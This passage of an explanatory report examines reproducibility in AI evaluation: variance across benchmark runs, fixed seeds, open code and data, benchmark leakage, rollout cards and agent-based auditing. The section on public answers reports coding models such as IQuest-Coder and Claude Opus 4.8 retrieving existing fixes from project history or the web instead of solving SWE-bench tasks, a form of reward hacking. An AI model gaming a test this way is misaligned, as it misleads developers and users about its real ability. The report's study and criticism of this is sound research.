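Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4. The agent could now install large software packages and run tests that needed a lot of memory, so the benchmark had become easier. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, a fivefold increase in memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

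Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses Anthropic's method to set its limits on time, memory and processing power, and has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Anthropic noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because the hosted model responded more slowly when demand was high, but did not measure this.

### Twenty-three runs of LiveMCPBench

A language model that judges results adds its own variation. LiveMCPBench gives agents 95 tasks that require software tools. For each task, the default scoring program asks a model to write a list of criteria and then asks it whether the agent met them. Both the criteria and the verdict can vary, so the model may judge two identical attempts by different criteria.

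In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran the entire test 23 times with the same agent. The agent passed 55 tasks (57.9 per cent) in the worst run and 73 (76.8 per cent) in the best. The average was 69.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

If every task had the same 69.4 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the score would be √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or about 4.7 percentage points. It would be smaller if the tasks varied in difficulty around the same average. At the extreme, an agent that always passed the same 66 tasks and failed the other 29 would score 69.5 per cent every time.

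Independent random variation on each task, whether in the agent's work or the judge's verdict, can't produce a true standard deviation above 4.7 points. The observed standard deviation was 5.4 points, which suggests that some runs went better or worse on many tasks at once. A server problem or a change in a hosted model could cause this.

The 23 runs alone do not prove this, because the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 4.2 to 7.6 points. But the 4.7-point figure assumes that all tasks are equally difficult, which is unrealistic. DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. If it had the same chance of solving every task, the standard deviation would be 2.1 points, but Bjarnason and colleagues observed 1.0. If unequal difficulty also halved the figure for LiveMCPBench, independent luck would explain only about 2.4 points.

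Vaghasiya and colleagues did not separate the agent's variation from the judge's. Doing so would require the judge to score the same saved attempts several times. But averaging many runs would not correct the judge's consistent mistakes. Expert reviewers disagreed with the official verdict on 29 of the 95 tasks.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two systems each run LiveMCPBench once, and each system's score has a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 5.4 × √2, or 7.6 points. Two equally good systems would differ by at least 3 points about 70 per cent of the time. If one system really were 3 points better, it would still score lower about a third of the time.

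The number of runs needed per system is approximately 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)². The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference between equally good systems to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. For a difference of 3 points, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × (5.4 / 3)², or about 51 runs per system. The two systems together would need 9,690 task attempts.

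The table applies the formula to LiveMCPBench and to a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in the coding tests by Bjarnason and colleagues.

| True difference | Runs per system, standard deviation 1.5 | Runs per system, standard deviation 5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 | 458 |
| 2 points | 9 | 115 |
| 3 points | 4 | 51 |
| 5 points | 2 | 19 |
| 10 points | 1 | 5 |

One or two runs are enough only if researchers already know the standard deviation from earlier tests, since they cannot estimate it from a single run. More runs on the same tasks do not show whether the result would hold on other tasks. With 51 runs per system, a team could be confident that one agent is better on these 95 tasks, but the other agent might do better on a different 95.

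### What fixed seeds achieve and hide

A program with a fixed seed draws the same random numbers every time. If the rest of the system is deterministic, a developer can replay a failed run to look for the cause, and a second team can check a published score to the last digit. Researchers can also use the same seed to give two systems the same random inputs, such as starting positions, so that neither gets an easier set.

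But a single seed hides how much the result depends on chance. In the revival of Axelrod's second tournament, Tit for Tat won 63 per cent of 25,000 runs with different random numbers. A researcher who used only one seed would have found the same winner every time, and for more than a third of the seeds that winner would have been another strategy.

Trying different seeds reveals even less at temperature 0, because the software does not use random numbers to choose tokens. Pape and colleagues often obtained 12 identical scores, which shows that an engine can repeat its own results on one machine, but another engine may still score 16.6 points lower. A fixed seed also does not control the batch size on a busy server or the memory available to a coding agent.

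Researchers can keep the benefits of fixed seeds by running several and publishing every seed with its score. Others can then replay any run and see how much the scores vary. If a claim is meant to apply beyond one engine or machine, at least some of the runs should use a different engine or machine.

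## What open code and open test inputs make checkable

RBG's developers could show that two of the Ludii team's figures for RBG were wrong, because RBG 1.0 was public and anyone could time it again. They could not do the same for the unreleased version of Ludii. Cases like this are a common reason for asking researchers to publish their code and test inputs. The argument has four steps:

1. Readers should trust a comparison only if others can check it.
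2. Checking it requires the exact test inputs, code and settings.
3. Publishing these makes a check feasible.
4. If a check is feasible, someone will carry it out.

### Whether a check requires openness

Barba (2022), in *Defining the role of open source software in research reproducibility*, calls reproducibility "inseparable from transparency". According to *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), reproducibility is impossible without shared code and data. This is true almost by definition if reproducing a result means using the original team's artifacts, as it does for the ACM. But researchers can sometimes check the underlying claim without them. Facebook's team had no AlphaZero code and still showed that the method could reach superhuman strength at Go, though they could not check AlphaZero's 28 chess wins against Stockfish.

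Some claims require more exact materials to check than others. RBG was several times as fast as Ludii at chess in four comparisons on different machines and releases, so a reader can check that RBG was faster without the original setup, but would need that setup to check the exact ratio in any one comparison.

Readers have less reason to believe a result that nobody can check, even though it may be true. If a later result contradicts it, they may never find out why the two differ.

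### What each published item allows

"Open" can refer to several different things, and each supports a different kind of check.

| What the team publishes | What outsiders can do with it | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Game description | Compare its rules with another program's, for example by perft, and run the same game on another reasoner | Whether the published speed is right |
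| Test questions and answers | Look for errors and test other systems | How the published score arose |
| Harness and settings | Rerun the test and see how it treats crashes and unreadable answers | What happened in the original runs |
| Saved outputs | Regrade them under another scoring rule | Whether the system would do as well again |
| Compiled program | Time it and observe what it does | Why it is fast, or which steps it skips |
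| Source code of the system | Find the cause of a result, repair faults and test changes | Whether this version produced the published score |

Readers who doubt the 63 wins in the breakthrough example could read the harness code and find the rule that awarded a win whenever the opponent ran out of time. They could also go through the saved games and count the 40 that the opponent forfeited. If they had only the compiled playing program, they could play new games but might never learn that the original score came mostly from forfeits.

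Researchers who have only a compiled program can do little more than time it, but that can be enough to overturn a claim about speed. The RBG team reversed most of the 2019 results using a public release of Ludii. Because the team could not read Ludii's core code, it had to guess at the reasons for several of the differences.

### Ludii's code and licence

RBG was open source in 2019, and its developers published their game descriptions and the commands for their tests. Ludii was free to download, but its core code was closed. When a user asked about the source code on Ludii's forum in November 2020 (xenos1984, 2020), one of Ludii's developers replied that the team had released most of its AI code but had no immediate plans to release the core game code or the compiler, which turns game descriptions into playable games.

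xenos1984 wanted to know what some ludemes actually did. The documentation explained that one of them detects a line of pieces, but not whether the line had to be straight or could follow connected points around a circle. Someone with the full Ludii description of a game might therefore still not know its exact rules. GDL descriptions don't have this gap, because they must define everything the game uses. The short descriptions that make Ludii convenient also make access to its code more important.

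xenos1984 had sometimes looked inside the closed-source program's file to find out why a ludeme misbehaved, but found this less useful than documented source code would have been.

Ludii later became source-available, so anyone can now read how it detects a line. Its licence limits changing and reusing the code, which matters little if a researcher only wants to run a speed test and explain the result. It matters more if the test requires a modified version, perhaps with one of the playout shortcuts switched off, because others can repeat that test only if the researcher may share the modification. Barba notes that other researchers have called for licences that permit reuse, modification and redistribution. Permission to modify code also helps long after publication. For example, the team that revived Axelrod's second tournament had to alter the old Fortran code before it would compile with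 a modern compiler.

### Reproducing 22 highly cited papers

To measure how much sharing helps, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, set out to reproduce the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, according to a database search in January 2018. They excluded eight of the 30, including the 2016 paper on AlphaGo, because they could not get the necessary data or hardware. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22 and did not ask the original authors for help.

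| Materials available | Papers | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result | At least partly reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 86% |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 33% |
| Total | 22 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 50% |

Gundersen and colleagues called a paper fully reproduced if every experiment they completed agreed with the original, even if they had not completed them all. They counted each method on each dataset as one experiment, and they completed every experiment in only three papers. For one paper with ten experiments, they completed only one. For another with 68, one experiment agreed with the original and about seven did not, and they counted that paper as a partial success.

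The preprint's main table contradicted its text by labelling one of the seven papers with code and data a full success and two of them failures. Gundersen and colleagues changed the labels in the version published at the AAAI conference in 2025. Readers can confirm that the new labels fit the definition, because both versions list how many experiments agreed for each paper. For one of the two papers first labelled failures, all six completed experiments agreed.

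The sample is small enough that a gap at least this large, in either direction, would arise about 6 per cent of the time even if sharing code made no difference. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 42 to almost 100 per cent for papers with code and data, and 12 to 62 per cent for papers with data only.

The team also tested the two groups of papers differently. It could run the code when it was available, but otherwise had to write its own version within 40 hours, and it ran out of time on most of those papers. The gap between the groups therefore partly measures how much work shared code saves. Saving that work is a benefit, but the gap doesn't show that papers with open code are more often correct. Authors who share code may also be more careful, or have methods that are easier to run.

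Gundersen and colleagues found no link between how well code was documented and whether reproduction succeeded, and concluded that poorly documented or incomplete code does no harm as long as the authors share it. The evidence for this is thin. They recorded poor documentation in one paper, missing parts of the method in one and an unclear code version in three. Only the seven papers that shared code could show such faults, and reproduction succeeded for six of them, so almost any fault in the code would have looked harmless.

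Data problems looked more serious. In five papers, the online dataset did not match the one described, and the team reproduced none of the five papers' results. If the mismatch were irrelevant, all five would fail about 2 per cent of the time. But the team examined 20 kinds of problem, so one result this strong is not very surprising.

The 86 per cent figure is probably too high for ordinary papers. Gundersen and colleagues cite three other studies in which researchers ran shared code and could repeat only 25, 26 and 32 per cent of the work, though one of these studies covered just eight papers. Code from famous papers may work more often because its many users have already found and reported its faults.

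### Reimplementing 255 papers without their code

For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) wrote new code for 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017, without using the authors' code, and reproduced 162 of them (63.5 per cent). A paper generally counted as reproduced if the new code confirmed at least 75 per cent of its claims. For very large improvements, the same order of magnitude was enough, so a measured speedup of 300 times could confirm a claimed speedup of 700 times.

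Raff tried to reproduce papers without using their authors' code, and found no significant link between success and whether they had released it. This shows only that authors who release code don't write noticeably clearer or less clear papers. It doesn't contradict the study by Gundersen and colleagues, who examined whether having the code helps.

The best predictor of success was how many times Raff had to read a paper before the new code was nearly complete. All 45 papers that needed a single reading were reproducible. This measure is somewhat circular, since an attempt that is going well needs fewer rereadings. Replies from authors also predicted success. Raff sent questions about 50 papers and succeeded with 22 of the 26 whose authors replied, compared with 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. Authors with unreliable results may be less willing to answer, so the replies may not explain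 the whole difference. Still, many papers probably left out details that their authors knew, and the code might have supplied them without an email.

Raff alone made all 255 attempts, and another programmer might have succeeded with different papers. Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster. The longest successful attempt took four and a half years, with interruptions.

### Copying mistakes along with code

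*A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (Raff and Farris, 2022) argues that published code can make research less reliable. It uses "replication" to mean rerunning the original code and "reproducibility" to mean getting the result without that code, which is the reverse of the ACM's usage.

When code is available, other researchers tend to build on it instead of writing their own, so its mistakes and unexplained choices spread. Authors can leave details out of the paper because readers will find them in the code. Reviewers may run the code and get the expected number without checking that the code matches the paper. Without code, a method spreads only if others can rebuild it from the paper. According to Raff and Farris, each rebuild tests the method, and failed attempts push the authors to explain it better.

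Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, a 2013 method that represents words as lists of numbers. Many researchers studied it using the original code or direct translations of that code, but no one publicly documented for six years that the code's steps differ from the paper's. A 2014 follow-up extended the method to paragraphs, and they report that even its co-authors could not reproduce it. The follow-up was also in the 22-paper study, where the team had the data but no code and got no result in 40 hours.

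Another example is Adam, a popular method for adjusting a neural network during training. Many people have reimplemented it, but neither the paper nor the code shows how its authors chose the default settings. Researchers in different areas began changing those settings, which made later work harder to reproduce.

Raff and Farris are right that rerunning code can't detect a mistake in it. They cite studies from the 1990s in which independently written programs for the same algorithm, given the same inputs, agreed to only one significant figure, even though each program could have repeated its own output perfectly.

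Their case for withholding code is weaker. They do not claim that closed code is usually better, and they acknowledge that they have no comparable evidence and do not know how to design a good experiment. The word2vec example also supports openness, because someone found the steps that differed by comparing the public code with the paper. With secret code, failed rebuilds would have shown that something was wrong but not what. Rebuilding can also be very expensive, as it was for AlphaZero.

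A second team can get most of both benefits by writing its own version from the paper first and then comparing it with the original code. Reimplementing the tested method is a useful check. If the team also reimplements the benchmark, it can create an undocumented variant, so it should normally use the original harness and game descriptions as well as any new ones.

### Public answers and IQuest-Coder

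Publishing test inputs can also give systems access to the answers. The tasks in SWE-bench come from bugs in public software projects, whose developers have already published the fixes.

In January 2026, a 40-billion-parameter model from IQuestLab's IQuest-Coder family of coding models appeared to beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* credits a developer known as Xeophon with discovering that the model had read existing fixes in the test environment instead of solving the problems. The environment contained each project's full history, including changes made after the bug report.

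According to aicybr's blog post *IQuest-Coder-V1*, IQuestLab had used an outdated version of the test environment. When it repeated the test with the official version, the score fell from 81.4 to 76.2 per cent. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the lower figure and does not mention the outdated environment.

The difference equals 26 of the 500 tasks. It only roughly measures the leak's effect, because two runs of the same agent can differ by several points anyway. Saved records are better evidence, since a reader can look for each time a model opened a later fix. IQuestLab's *IQuest-Coder-V1* provides the evaluation code and complete run records for its SWE-bench Verified result, so outsiders can at least check that run.

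The problem is larger for some newer models. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer, measured how scores change when agents can't see a project's later history and have only restricted internet access. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports these results for two related benchmarks:

| Model | SWE-bench Pro, normal | SWE-bench Pro, restricted | SWE-bench Multilingual, normal | SWE-bench Multilingual, restricted |
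|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | Less than 1 point lower | 76.3% | 76.1% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points in the normal test but trailed it by 4.5 points in the restricted one.

Jain also found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known fix in 63 per cent of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. Those successes account for about 55 points of its score, but the restrictions lowered the score by only 14, so the model could probably have solved most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. Cursor has its own private benchmark to promote, but its own model's score dropped the most, so self-interest is unlikely to explain the main result.

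Benchmark maintainers can repair most of this damage without making their tests secret. SWE-bench now removes later changes from the projects it gives to agents, and its harness can stay public. But restricting the environment can't help if a model saw the fixes during training.

Open game descriptions have a much smaller drawback. The rules of breakthrough, for example, don't list the correct moves. A developer could still tune a reasoner to the published games, but testers can guard against this by adding new games and publishing their descriptions only after the test.

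### Private tests and outside testers

Jain prefers tasks from private projects, where agents can use the internet normally without finding the answer. But outsiders can't check a private test for mistakes. Expert reviewers could dispute LiveMCPBench's official verdicts only because they could examine the tasks and the agent's work.

Running a private test on a hosted model also reveals the questions to the host. Epoch AI notes that model developers' own services often guarantee less data security than other hosts, so evaluators may avoid those services for private tests. But the other hosts can introduce errors that make the score less reliable, and replicating a known score through them takes a lot of work and money.

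A trusted outside tester can reduce how much readers need to check themselves. When Epoch AI runs tests for its *SWE-bench Verified* page, it blocks network access and deletes all project history after the original bug report. It also publishes its task definitions, which it describes as extremely close to the code it ran. It plans to link every result to an exact code revision, which is worthwhile because small differences in code can change a score. SWE-bench marks the leaderboard entries that its own team ran or directly checked.

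Epoch AI found that developers' reported results on GPQA-Diamond match those of independent runs. But outside testers may have conflicts of interest too. The Decoder reports that OpenAI secretly funded the development of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. A tester with a private benchmark should at least disclose who paid for it and who has seen the questions.

Testers can also publish the result for every task without revealing the task itself. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page covers 134 systems on 500 tasks, or 67,000 passes and failures. The lab fitted a statistical model that predicts each result from the system's ability and the task's difficulty. Given one pass and one failure that were not used to fit the model, it assigned the pass a higher probability of success about 94 per cent of the time. Readers could use such predictions to find suspicious results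 to check first, such as a weak system solving several very hard tasks. These results would not prove cheating.

### What journals and conferences require

The argument for openness assumes that someone will carry out the check, and this last step has the least support. In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a challenge that invited people to reproduce its accepted papers. According to Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, the challenge covered 173 of 1,427 papers, or 12 per cent. Researchers usually need a reason to spend time on someone else's result. RBG's developers had one because the Ludii team's figures made RBG look slow. Without such a reason, even a public program may go untested, as CadiaPlayer did.

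NeurIPS also introduced a checklist on which authors state whether they have reported details such as their data, code and settings. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) compares it to the checklists that pilots and surgeons use to prevent oversights. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) reports that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR require detailed checklists but don't award badges, while several software engineering venues offer badges and a separate review of artifacts.

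A checklist can remind honest authors of something they forgot, but it doesn't verify their answers. As *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out, an author who invented the results could still answer "yes" to every question.

Gundersen and colleagues cite evidence that public code became more common after the checklists were introduced, but the increase has not lasted. Hicsonmez and colleagues examined papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that the share with public code fell at all five in 2025. At CVPR and ICLR, the decline began in 2023. The share fell even though papers with code had more than twice as many citations on average. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) reports a similar link for the papers in Raff's study. Sharing code may attract citations, but popular or well-funded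 teams may simply be more likely to share it.

The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) adopted four measures, which Gundersen, Helmert and Hoos described in 2024:

- Authors complete a reproducibility checklist.
- Structured abstracts present the main parts of each paper in a fixed order.
- Badges mark papers with open data, open code or an independent reproduction.
- Researchers can publish reproducibility reports, which present a public implementation and validation of an earlier JAIR paper.

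The reports are the most direct response to the shortage of people who check results, because they let researchers publish their reproductions. Raff and Farris had similarly asked conferences for special tracks for reproducibility research, with clear instructions for reviewers, who often reject such work for lacking a new method.

Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a less demanding check for cases where authors can't release their code. Authors would submit their experiment logs, the system's outputs and the program that calculates the score. A reviewer would compare the logs with the paper and rerun the calculation. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, running the calculation took about five minutes for a short program and 45 to 60 minutes for a longer one. This check would catch mistakes in calculating or copying a score, but not forged outputs or a system that had trained on the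 test data.

### Rollout cards

Masters and colleagues designed rollout cards for agents, whose scores often leave out most of what happened. A rollout card is a set of files published with a score. Its core is the full record of each attempt, including the timing and any files the agent produced. The record also includes crashes and cancellations, so a program can't silently drop them.

The card also lists every reporting rule that produced a score, with its version and settings. Each rule has a "drops manifest" that lists which parts of the record the rule used and which it ignored or excluded. For the breakthrough test, the manifest might show that the rule used only the winner of each game and ignored how the game ended. A reader would then know to check the endings and would find the 40 forfeits in the record.

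Teams don't have to publish everything. The card states whether the record is complete, redacted, available only on request or reduced to a summary, and gives the reason for any omission. The option to withhold material is particularly useful for private tests, because the full record of a successful attempt usually contains the solution.

Masters and colleagues built the format into ERGON, their open-source software for training agents, and released 21 examples, 17 of them with run records. Other software can produce the same files. The format makes omissions visible, but it can't prove that the recorded runs took place or that the team reported every run. A team could run an agent ten times and publish an accurate card for only the best one. To prevent this, an outside tester could perform the runs, or the team could announce the number of runs in advance.

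### Checks by AI agents

AI agents could make checking results much less work, which would help because too few people are willing to do it. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite Paper2Code, a system of several language-model agents that writes code from the text of a paper. It had a replication rate of roughly 45 per cent on a public benchmark. This can't be compared directly with Raff's 63.5 per cent, because the papers and the criteria for success were different. Paper2Code is also just one early system, and agents built on the latest models would probably do better.

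A failed attempt by an agent is weak evidence about the paper, because the agent may have made a mistake. Success is stronger evidence, but only if the agent worked independently. Raff excluded any paper whose code he had seen before reproducing it. An agent with internet access could copy the original code, including any bugs, and a model could do the same from memory if the code was in its training data. Cursor's results show that agents look up existing solutions when they can. A team that wants an independent check should block access to the original code and save the agent's full record.

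Agents can also read records that people don't have time to read. Cursor used an agent to examine 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, which would take a person about 122 hours at ten minutes per record. The agent judged whether each attempt had retrieved a known answer, without information on which attempts had passed. Jain reports that it found fixes taken from the public web in 57 per cent of the attempts and from the project's history in 9 per cent.

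The auditing agent can make mistakes too, so people should check a sample of its decisions. If the team publishes the records and the agent's decisions, outsiders can also check the decisions or run a different auditor on the same attempts.
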